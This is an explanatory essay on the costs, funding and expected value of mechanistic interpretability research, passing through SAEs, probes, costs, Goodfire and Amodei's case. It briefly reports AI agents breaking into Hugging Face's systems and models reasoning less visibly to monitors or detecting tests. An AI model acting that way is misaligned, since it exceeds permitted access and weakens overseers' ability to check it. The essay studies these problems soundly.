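# The Expected Value and Diminishing Returns of Mechanistic Interpretability Research

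## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what does it mean to ask whether it pays?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that produce it. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units, and its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the startup Goodfire and several universities do much of it.

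Mechanistic interpretability could help with AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. Hyperdimensional's October 2026 essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* says that fully solving interpretability would let developers switch off the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and watch models in use with something close to a permanent brain scan. It also says the field is very far from this. The work takes money, computing power and scarce researchers, all of which other safety projects could use. Whether it is worth these resources depends partly on how neural networks work and partly on what one means by "worth it".

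### How a language model gets from text to prediction

A language model does one thing over and over. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat and". Software cuts it into tokens and looks up a long list of numbers for each. Those lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list at "and" comes to carry something about the cat. A feed-forward step, which contains most of the units that researchers call neurons, then transforms the list at each position separately. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

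*hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ*

Here *hₗ* is the list of numbers for one token after layer *l*, *aₗ* is the output of the attention step and *fₗ* is the output of the feed-forward step. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by another table of numbers to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The system then picks a token, such as "purred", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

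A network's weights are the strengths of its connections, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. An activation is a number that part of the network computes while processing a particular input. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight and activation. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that recording a handful of neurons in a mouse can take five years, while a few minutes are enough to look at billions of signals in an artificial network.

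Although nothing is secret, the way the model is trained keeps its builders from reading off why it wrote "purred". The network begins with random weights and makes a prediction. An algorithm then nudges the weights in whatever direction would have made the prediction better, and the cycle repeats billions of times. This procedure favours accurate predictions, whether or not a person could follow the resulting layout, and no step labels any weight. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses a common phrase for this, that models are "grown, not built". Scale makes them even harder to understand. GPT-2 XL, an early language model that is tiny by present standards, already has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

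Bau reduces the problem to asking what information the network holds and what it uses that information for. The field's tools differ in which of these questions they address.

### The vocabulary, in a network of three neurons

This toy example has a layer of three neurons in a model whose input covers only four subjects. It extends an example in Astral Codex Ten. Each row gives the neurons' activations when the text is about that subject alone.

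| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction among its activations. The toy model has four features, including the cat feature, whose direction is (1, 1, 0), an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. Several features can be active together. In the toy model their activations add, so a cat on a chair gives (2, 1, 1). In a real model, as Rai and colleagues illustrate, the token "dog" may activate features for "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" at once.

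Someone who watched neuron 1 alone would see it switch on for cats, chairs and rain. This apparent response of one neuron to several unrelated things is called polysemanticity. It was an early disappointment to researchers, who had hoped to find one neuron per concept. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The toy example fits four features into three neurons, but the overlap creates ambiguity, because cat, chair and bread at half strength each add up to (1, 1, 1), which is also the pattern for rain. This matters little if those three subjects seldom appear together. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed it in an October 2026 essay that thezvi quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*.

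If features overlap, reading them requires some way of pulling them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the common design, training minimises the quantity

*‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)*

where *a* is the original list of activations, *â* is the SAE's reconstruction of it, each *z* is the strength (zero or more) at which the SAE uses one dictionary item, and λ sets how heavily such use counts. Suppose the SAE has learned the four rows of the table and receives (1, 1, 1). It can reconstruct this perfectly as rain at strength 1, or just as perfectly as cat, chair and bread at strength 0.5 each. The strengths sum to 1 in one case and 1.5 in the other, so the penalty favours rain. That is usually the right answer, and now and then it isn't. Note also that nobody tells the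 SAE what its dictionary items mean. They come out as bare directions, and a person, or another AI model, has to name each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property chosen in advance. To detect cats, a researcher collects texts with and without cats, records the activations, and fits a weighting such as neuron 1 plus neuron 2 minus neuron 3. Cat scores 2, rain scores 1, and chair and bread score 0, so a threshold of 1.5 separates cat from the rest. But a text with enough rain in it can push the activations to (2, 2, 2), which also scores 2 and is wrongly flagged as cat. Astral Codex Ten points out another weakness: if the model has separate directions for cats as pets and cats in biology, a probe trained on pet stories may miss cats in biology texts.

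A probe can show that information about cats is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Steering helps test this by adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. For example, adding the cat direction (1, 1, 0) while the toy model reads about bread changes the activations from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 1). If the model then starts writing about cats, later layers evidently use that direction. Overlap between features also causes problems for steering. Subtracting the cat direction from the activations for a text about rain leaves (0, 0, 1), which damages the rain feature even though the text never mentioned a cat.

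A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the toy example, a circuit might consist of an attention step that carries "cat" to the end of the sentence, the three neurons, and a later neuron that reads the cat direction and raises the score of "purred". Rai and colleagues describe a real circuit that earlier researchers found in a small language model. The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the correct continuation of "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D" is "urs". One attention component records at each token which token came just before, so the position of "urs" holds the information that "D" preceded it. A later component, working at the final "D", uses this information to find that position and raises the probability of "urs". If this account is right, the model should also continue other repeated strings,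 including nonsense ones, which a researcher can test.

### White-box and black-box methods

SAEs, probes, steering and circuit analysis are white-box methods, which use a model's internal activations or weights. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model detects that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than usual. A black-box tester reads the written reasoning for remarks about tests, or varies the wording of the task and compares the answers. A white-box tester trains a probe to detect an internal representation of "this is a test" and runs it during the task.

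Black-box methods are generally cheaper and need no theory of the model's internals, but they can't read reasoning that the model does not write down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI described the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra as less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey has a stake in the conclusion because he is explaining an interpretability team's plans, but the observation about OpenAI's model comes from a competitor. If the trend holds, black-box monitoring will catch less over time, which strengthens the case for having some white-box alternative but doesn't settle which one.

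Looking inside a model is different from understanding it. A company can run a probe for years without anybody learning how the model computes anything. Astral Codex Ten calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique" and says it teaches very little about how AIs work. Researchers also used probes well before the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" was common. Rai and colleagues nonetheless count any work that describes a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability, though they note complaints that parts of the field rediscover older techniques.

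Two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the field has been worth the investment, because they define the field differently. Under the broad definition, every successful probe counts as a return on that investment. Under a narrow one, the probe is the baseline, meaning the simpler or cheaper method against which a new method is compared, and an SAE that only matches it adds no value.

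### Three different questions about value

Arguments about whether interpretability "pays" often conflate the record of the whole field, the value of the next hire, and the comparison with other work. In a hypothetical example that separates them, four equally good teams enter the field one after another. Each team costs 20 units, and benefits are measured in the same units. The field's total benefit is 100 units with one team, 150 with two, 175 with three and 185 with four.

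The field was easily worth funding, because its total value is 185 and its total cost is 80. The average value per team is about 46, more than twice what a team costs.

The latest expansion was not worth it, because the fourth team added 10 units of value and cost 20. The marginal return is the value added by one more unit of money or labour. If *V(n)* is the total value with *n* teams, the average is *V(n)/n* and the margin is *V(n) − V(n−1)*. Someone who looked at the average of 46 and hired a fifth team would probably spend more than that team's work was worth.

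The work also has to beat its alternatives. Suppose any of these teams could produce 40 units by working on black-box monitoring. Then two teams should stay in interpretability, because expanding from one team to two added 50. Expanding from two to three added only 25, so the third team should work on monitoring instead, even though its interpretability work is worth more than its cost of 20.

The example has diminishing returns, meaning each additional unit of effort produces less than the one before. When returns diminish, the average return is always higher than the return on the next unit, so a field's good record makes its next project look better than it is. If returns are rising instead, a poor record makes the next hire look worse than it is. In either case, money already spent can't be recovered. Diminishing returns can still be high. Expanding from one team to two brought less than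 starting the field did, but was still an excellent use of 20 units.

Real funders don't know these numbers in advance, so they have to work with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A team with a 1% chance of producing 5,000 units and a 99% chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 50 units. A lack of results is therefore weaker evidence against such a team than against one that promised small, steady gains.

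### Two senses of diminishing returns

"Diminishing returns" has a further ambiguity in this field, because effort doesn't produce safety directly. Effort produces understanding, and understanding then produces some benefit, whether in safety or in commerce. Returns can fall at either step. Write *U(e)* for the understanding that effort *e* produces and *B(U)* for the benefit of that understanding. The value of a little more effort is then a product:

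*marginal value = B′(U) × U′(e)*

*U′(e)* is how much more of the model we can explain with one more unit of effort, and *B′(U)* is how much benefit we gain from one more unit of understanding.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to mortgage assessment as a field where the law requires explainable decisions, so opacity is a legal barrier to using AI models. A lender might hire a team to explain its assessment model, and the team might explain 1,000 features in the first year, 300 in the second and 100 in the third, because it explained the easy ones first. Measured by features explained, the returns would fall sharply. But if the last 100 include the feature the model uses to infer an applicant's ethnicity from their address, and the regulator will approve the model only if that feature is found and removed, the third year's work would earn the lender more than the first two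 years' work combined.

With better software, the same lender's team could explain 1,000 features every year. The first 1,000 might happen to include everything the regulator asks about, while those explained in the second and third years concern punctuation, street names and date formats. The team's understanding would still grow at the same rate after the first year, but the new explanations would no longer be useful.

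The two terms can also move in opposite directions, and then only their product matters. If a year of work explains a third as much as it used to, but each explained part is worth four times as much, the return on that year has risen by a third. This could happen when the aim is assurance. Explaining half of a model does little to guarantee that it contains no hidden mechanism for deception, since the mechanism could be in the other half, and most of the benefit may come from explaining the last and hardest parts. By contrast, a single good feature might be enough to monitor for one known kind of misbehaviour. So a graph showing that each additional feature takes more work to find, or that an SAE captures ever more of a model, can't establish the value of the research unless we also know what the understanding is for.

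The value of interpretability research also depends on how well its findings apply to other models. Rai and colleagues use "universality" for the extent to which similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. If universality is high, researchers who work out a circuit in a small model also learn about the next large one. If it is low, they must start again with each model, and earlier work loses some of its value with each new release.

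### How the field's aims have changed

Mechanistic interpretability began with networks that recognise images. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues drew on these networks to set out features, circuits and universality as the field's objects of study. They hoped to identify what individual neurons detect and then trace how the connections combine simple detectors into complex ones. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, made this difficult from the start. One much-cited neuron fired for both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars.

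Researchers then applied the approach to language models. Anthropic's research series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, published a mathematical framework for language-model circuits in December 2021 and a study of the repeated-string circuit in March 2022. Later that year, two papers in the series addressed polysemanticity. In one, researchers changed the network's design so that more of its neurons would match concepts people understand. The other used toy models small enough for researchers to work out fully where the mixing of concepts comes from.

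In 2023, sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate the mixed features in real activations, at first in a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten, optimism was high and tens of millions of dollars came in because people expected the method to scale. The blog describes the mood turning in 2024 and 2025. Different teams' dictionaries of features for the same model disagreed, features that had looked precise turned out to be vague, and practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. This is a blogger's condensed history, and the individual findings need a closer look, but it explains why the field now has two camps.

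Ambitious interpretability aims at a complete or nearly complete understanding of how a network works. Pragmatic interpretability applies whatever method works to specific safety problems, often with only partial understanding. Google DeepMind's team announced its move from the ambitious to the pragmatic kind in a December 2025 post by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, ties the work to proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models meant to track progress towards a larger goal.

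*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is the ambitious camp's reply. It accepts that less ambitious work may bring more immediate value, but argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on in a model, and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. In the terms above, the ambitious camp is betting that *U′(e)* will not fall much and that the largest benefits come late. The pragmatic camp would rather get benefits from partial understanding now, and check as it goes that they are real.

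## What does the research cost, and who pays for it?

Interpretability research needs people, computing power and access to models. People are probably the largest expense, and they are the hardest to count. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't regularly publish the size of their interpretability teams, and universities list staff by department, so outsiders can learn little from those lists about the methods researchers use.

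### How many people work on it

The closest available count covers all technical AI safety research, not just interpretability. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety full-time, up from about 300 in 2022, which implies growth of roughly 26% a year. He counted organisations and estimated the staff of each, so the total is partly a guess. Interpretability was one of the larger categories on his list, which suggests that the number of people working on it is in the low hundreds, but this figure is even less certain. A broader definition would give a higher number, because many university researchers study the internals of language models without calling it safety work.

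The field extends beyond the large companies. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers share features and circuits, has releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. These releases give some idea of who publishes, but not of how many people each group employs.

Adding up each organisation's hiring would overstate the field's growth, since people move between employers. Tom McGrath, chief scientist at Goodfire, founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind, and his colleague Nick Cammarata used to work at OpenAI. In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire's February 2026 funding announcement, the staff describe leaving startups and nonprofits they had founded and putting academic careers on hold. When Goodfire hires a researcher from DeepMind, the field gains no one, whereas hiring the founder of an unrelated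 startup adds a person to the field but takes them away from that startup's work.

### The computing bill

Take a team that wants a dictionary of features for a large language model. It first has to run text through the model and save the activations on which the SAE will train. The space this takes is

*storage = tokens × layers × numbers per token × bytes per number*

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a large-scale study of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire saved the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia. Each layer represents each token with about 7,000 numbers. At two bytes per number, the activations would fill about 43 terabytes, which compression reduced to 33. That is more than 2,000 times the size of the text that produced them.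 Kimi K2 has 61 layers, so saving the activations of all of them would take about 2,000 terabytes.

A bigger model raises this cost because its lists of activations are longer, so each token takes more space, and because the SAE needs more tokens. Goodfire puts the number at tens of millions of tokens for smaller models and billions for one the size of Kimi K2, because a large model represents more concepts and finer distinctions between them.

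The computation was cheap. Goodfire used ten machines with eight GPUs each (the chips that run most AI models), and each machine processed 14,000 tokens a second. The job took six hours, or 480 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,440 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Most of the cost was probably the engineering needed to finish in six hours. To run large models quickly, software merges text from unrelated requests, cuts long documents into chunks and spreads the work over several chips. Goodfire's engineers had to copy out the activations, which are lists of numbers, without slowing the model down, then match each list to its token. They estimate that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

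They also saved effort by having the model read finished text instead of writing new text. A model can process many tokens of existing text at once, but it produces new ones one at a time. A team studying a model while it works through a problem can sometimes use the same shortcut by letting the model write its answers first, then running the finished transcripts back through it.

The team then trains the dictionaries. An SAE needs one set of weights to detect each dictionary item and another to write it back into the reconstruction, so for lists of *d* numbers and a dictionary of *m* items it has about 2*dm* weights. With 7,000 numbers and 100,000 items, a single layer's dictionary has 1.4 billion weights. Teams usually train several dictionaries per layer and compare them, because nobody knows in advance how many items a dictionary should have or how heavily the training should penalise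 using many of them at once.

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, shows how much computation and storage a thorough job requires. The team trained more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. Together the SAEs contain more than 30 million features. Google DeepMind reported that the project used about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, the middle-sized model, and saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations.

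The computing and storage costs can be roughly estimated in dollars. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion weights and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 4.3 × 10²³ in total. Fifteen percent of that is 6.5 × 10²². A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 45,000 hours, which costs about $135,000 at $3 an hour. Storing 22,500 terabytes at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $450,000 for every month the team kept the data. These estimates use rental prices and leave out salaries and failed experiments. The true figures will differ because Google owns its data centres and uses its own chips. But the estimates suggest that storage can cost more than arithmetic, and that the computation for even a very large release costs less than employing a handful of skilled researchers for a year.

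The features in the dictionary then need labels. A person who spent one minute on each of Gemma Scope's 30 million features would need about 250 working years, so researchers leave most of the labelling to a language model. If each label takes 2,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens, labelling all 30 million features costs $60,000. Checking the labels costs extra, and they go out of date as the models that write them improve. Neuronpedia has already refreshed its automatic labels for Gemma Scope.

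Many teams save money by studying only part of a model. When Goodfire released dictionaries for two of Meta's Llama models, it trained them on layer 19 of the smaller model and layer 50 of the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. An average of 91 dictionary items were active for each token in the smaller model and 121 in the larger one, and a person would have to read that many labels on average to fully explain one token's activations at that single layer.

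### What has to be paid for again

A dictionary describes the activations of one set of weights, so when a company trains a new model, the team has to collect activations, train SAEs and label features again. Google DeepMind did this for its next generation of models, Gemma 3, and released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. That project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion SAE weights. The second release also covers more models and includes additional kinds of tools, so the increase doesn't show that each explained feature became more expensive.

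Several things do carry over. Other researchers can use a published dictionary at almost no extra cost for as long as they study the same model. Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, and it hosts Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, so a student can look up a feature without renting a GPU. Software carries over too. Goodfire built its tool for steering Kimi K2 on the system it had written to collect activations. Researchers' skills are probably the most durable asset, since someone who has trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 will make fewer mistakes on Gemma 3.

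Large, shared releases of dictionaries save money when many people study the same model. If 50 groups each paid $100,000 to build the same dictionary, the field would spend $5 million on something one group could have built and given away. But companies can't easily share dictionaries for their unreleased models, whose behaviour often matters most for safety.

### Goodfire and the arrival of venture capital

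Private investment in interpretability is easiest to trace at Goodfire, because the company announces its funding rounds. It first raised a $7 million seed round. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Menlo Ventures led the next round, of $50 million, in April 2025, less than a year after the company's founding. In February 2026 Goodfire announced a further $150 million, in a round led by B Capital that valued the company at $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million. The valuation is investors' estimate of what the whole company is worth, not an amount spent on research.

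Not all of Goodfire's $207 million will go towards safety. The company sells a platform for inspecting and changing models, and it describes two main uses: designing and monitoring models deliberately, which includes reducing errors such as invented facts, and extracting scientific knowledge from models trained on biological and other data, with partners such as the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. It also funds basic research and says that alignment, making AI systems reliably do what people intend, is part of its mission. Goodfire doesn't publish a breakdown of its spending, and one piece of work can serve several of these aims.

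Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 round. Its reason, according to SVDaily, was that Dario Amodei considered mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that draws on reporting by The Information, says Anthropic invested $1 million, its first direct investment in another startup. That was only 2% of the round, so Amodei's endorsement may have helped Goodfire more than the money did.

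OpenAI's interest in Goodfire came later and involved much larger sums. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand what had caused its security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers believe. IT之家 reports that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The two sides did not agree on a sale,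 because Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

The reported price is over four times the February valuation, but it is weak evidence of the market value of interpretability because it comes from unnamed sources and no sale took place. A buyer might also have paid for scarce staff, for the software, or to keep both away from competitors. Still, the talks show that a leading AI developer wanted this expertise enough to consider paying billions for it, at a time when it had an urgent problem with its own models.

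### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the two companies announced a smaller arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire as one of four outside organisations whose staff will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI systems for safety risks. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for their findings is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

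Money alone doesn't buy access to a model's internals. The usual commercial interface returns text but not activations, so even an outside team with a generous budget can't study the inside of an unreleased system. OpenAI said in a blog post reported by ITPro that assessors can receive model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. A university group would find it very hard to obtain these at any price.

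Goodfire's actual level of access is less certain. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and questions what "deep access" means. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the extra interpretability work but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

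If Goodfire is in effect a contractor, as that last description suggests, then OpenAI is buying interpretability as a service, and the arrangement counts as spending on the company's own products as much as on independent oversight. The press coverage gives neither a fee nor the number of Goodfire researchers involved. The only staffing figure comes from a parallel project described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to which Apollo Research commits six people for four months, or two person-years.

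Political pressure has also created some of the demand. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. If companies buy interpretability partly to satisfy governments and the public after an embarrassing incident, their spending could fall again once attention fades.

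### Grants and public money

Philanthropic and government funders usually pay for interpretability as part of a wider safety programme, so its share is hard to isolate. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research over five months. Its call listed 21 research areas, including the search for feature representations, monitoring through activations, toy models for interpretability and interpretability benchmarks. Open Philanthropy did not commit to dividing the money equally, but an equal split would have given those four areas about $7.6 million.

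The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, which had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The project funds research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under human control, and interpretability is one of many fields on its agenda. Its partners include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Adding the project's total to its partners' own safety budgets would count some of the money twice.

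In 2026, Schmidt Sciences also issued a call for interpretability proposals, offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models, such as knowingly giving a user bad advice. It presented the programme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment if the results were promising.

Some American public money has gone into infrastructure. In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University that lets researchers run experiments on the internals of large models they couldn't afford to host themselves. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the grounds that poorly understood systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives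 are at stake. The plan included no budget for the programme.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's three funding rounds | $207 million | The whole company, including products and work on scientific models |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | 21 areas of technical AI safety |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | Many fields of alignment research |
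| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Interpretability aimed at deceptive behaviour |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | Shared access to the internals of large models |

These amounts can't be added up because some are totals over several years and others are offers that may not have turned into grants. The table also doesn't include the internal budgets of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which could be larger than everything in it except Goodfire's funding.

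### How small the field is

If 200 people work on interpretability and each costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the field would cost $100 million a year. Both inputs are assumptions. Halving both gives $25 million and doubling both gives $400 million, so even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

The cost per person may also be rising, because researchers now use AI systems to do part of their work. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on AI tokens, and that some use more than $7,000 worth. At $600 a day, an interpretability researcher would spend $150,000 over 250 working days, adding 30% to the assumed cost of $500,000, though they might well get more done.

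Any of these totals is tiny next to the cost of building AI. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year that ended in June 2025. The central guess of $100 million is about 0.125% of that, and the high guess is about 0.5%. Cost to the industry is therefore unlikely to be what limits the research. A large AI developer could double its interpretability budget with little effect on its total spending, though it might not find twice as many good researchers. The small share is also little evidence of whether more money would be well spent, since a field can be small because investors have neglected it or because it has few good projects.

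### What the same people could do instead

The opportunity cost of a project is the value of the best alternative use of its resources. For interpretability, that cost is mainly researchers' time. If Goodfire had not existed, its venture capital would probably have gone to another technology startup, so the investment took little money away from other AI safety work. But a researcher who joins Goodfire may well have been working on AI safety already, or could have been.

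One alternative to interpretability research is investigating incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site investigating it. They had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A few more skilled people might have made a large difference, which is a reason to move some researchers from interpretability to investigation, provided they would be good at it.

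The opportunity cost varies from person to person. Imagine two researchers who would each produce 10 units of value in interpretability. One has spent years on the mathematics of neural networks and would produce 4 units as an investigator, while the other has a background in computer security and would produce 12. Moving the mathematician would lose 6 units, and moving the security specialist would gain 2. An argument that the field employs too many people might therefore hold for the security specialist but not for the mathematician. Students who haven't specialised yet give up less by choosing either path.

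A researcher who understands how AI models work could earn a high salary making them more capable. If interpretability is the only safety work that interests this researcher, they would probably work in ordinary AI development otherwise, so hiring them for interpretability takes almost nothing away from other safety work.

### What a grant adds once companies are paying

Commercial money changes the calculation for philanthropists. The benefit of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a foundation is considering a project worth 10 units, and there is a 60% chance that a company would pay for the same project if the foundation didn't. In that case the grant frees the company's money for something else. If the company spends it on a product feature with a safety value of 1 unit, the grant adds

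*0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 units*

If the company instead pays for its next-best interpretability project, worth 8 units, the grant adds 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 units. That is almost twice what it adds in the other case, and the foundation usually can't tell in advance which case it is in.

Commercial demand can also make researchers more expensive to hire. If companies bid up the cost of an experienced researcher from $250,000 to $500,000 a year, a $1 million grant pays for two years of work instead of four. High salaries may eventually attract more people into the field and ease the shortage, but training them takes time, and much of that training happens in the university groups that find it hardest to match the salaries.

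Funders can look for work that companies have little reason to finance. A firm that sells an interpretability platform gains little from a careful study showing that a cheaper method works just as well. A developer may not want outsiders to publish embarrassing findings about its models, and OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports. A grant to compare methods, or to give an independent group access to models, is therefore more likely to fund work that wouldn't happen otherwise.

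The division isn't strict, though. Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope and gave it away, and Goodfire has released dictionaries that anyone can use. Eric Schmidt co-founded the philanthropy that issued the interpretability call and also invested in Goodfire's $150 million round. A foundation that ruled out every topic of interest to companies would miss some valuable projects, including public versions of research that a company would have done but kept private.

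## What could success be worth, and what harm could the research do?

Understanding a model helps the public only when it changes what someone does, for instance when a company fixes a dangerous model before releasing it. Researchers have proposed many ways this could happen. Some require only a rough idea of what one part of a model does, while others require an explanation of nearly the whole model.

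### Amodei's case for a large payoff

Amodei makes the best-known case for a very large benefit in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that many of the risks from AI exist because nobody can see how the models work internally. Training might give a model a tendency to deceive that its developers never intended, and watching its behaviour is a poor way to detect this because a deceptive model would try to look harmless. He compares relying on behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

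Amodei wants developers to have something like an MRI scanner for AI. They would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They would then retrain the model and scan it again. He also expects other benefits. Developers might block jailbreaks systematically instead of finding them one at a time, as they do now, and biologists might learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences. Interpretability might even help people judge whether AI systems are sentient.

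Anthropic set a target that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", so a tool that caught nine kinds of problem out of ten might meet the target and still miss deception. His own forecast was slower. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

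Amodei worried that this would be too late, because he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. This is partly why he supports limits on chip exports to China, because a lead of one or two years could give democracies time to improve the tools before they build the most powerful systems. He also thinks partial progress is useful, since each advance makes problems somewhat easier to find.

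Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, and he writes that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. But he acknowledges that much work remains, since Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model and even a small model may contain a billion. He also concedes that a complete list wouldn't by itself reduce any risk. The comparison with MRI makes the task look easier than it is. Doctors learned to read scans by checking them against surgery and autopsies, but nobody has a collection of models that became deceptive on their own to check an AI scanner against.

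### Nanda's list of possible benefits

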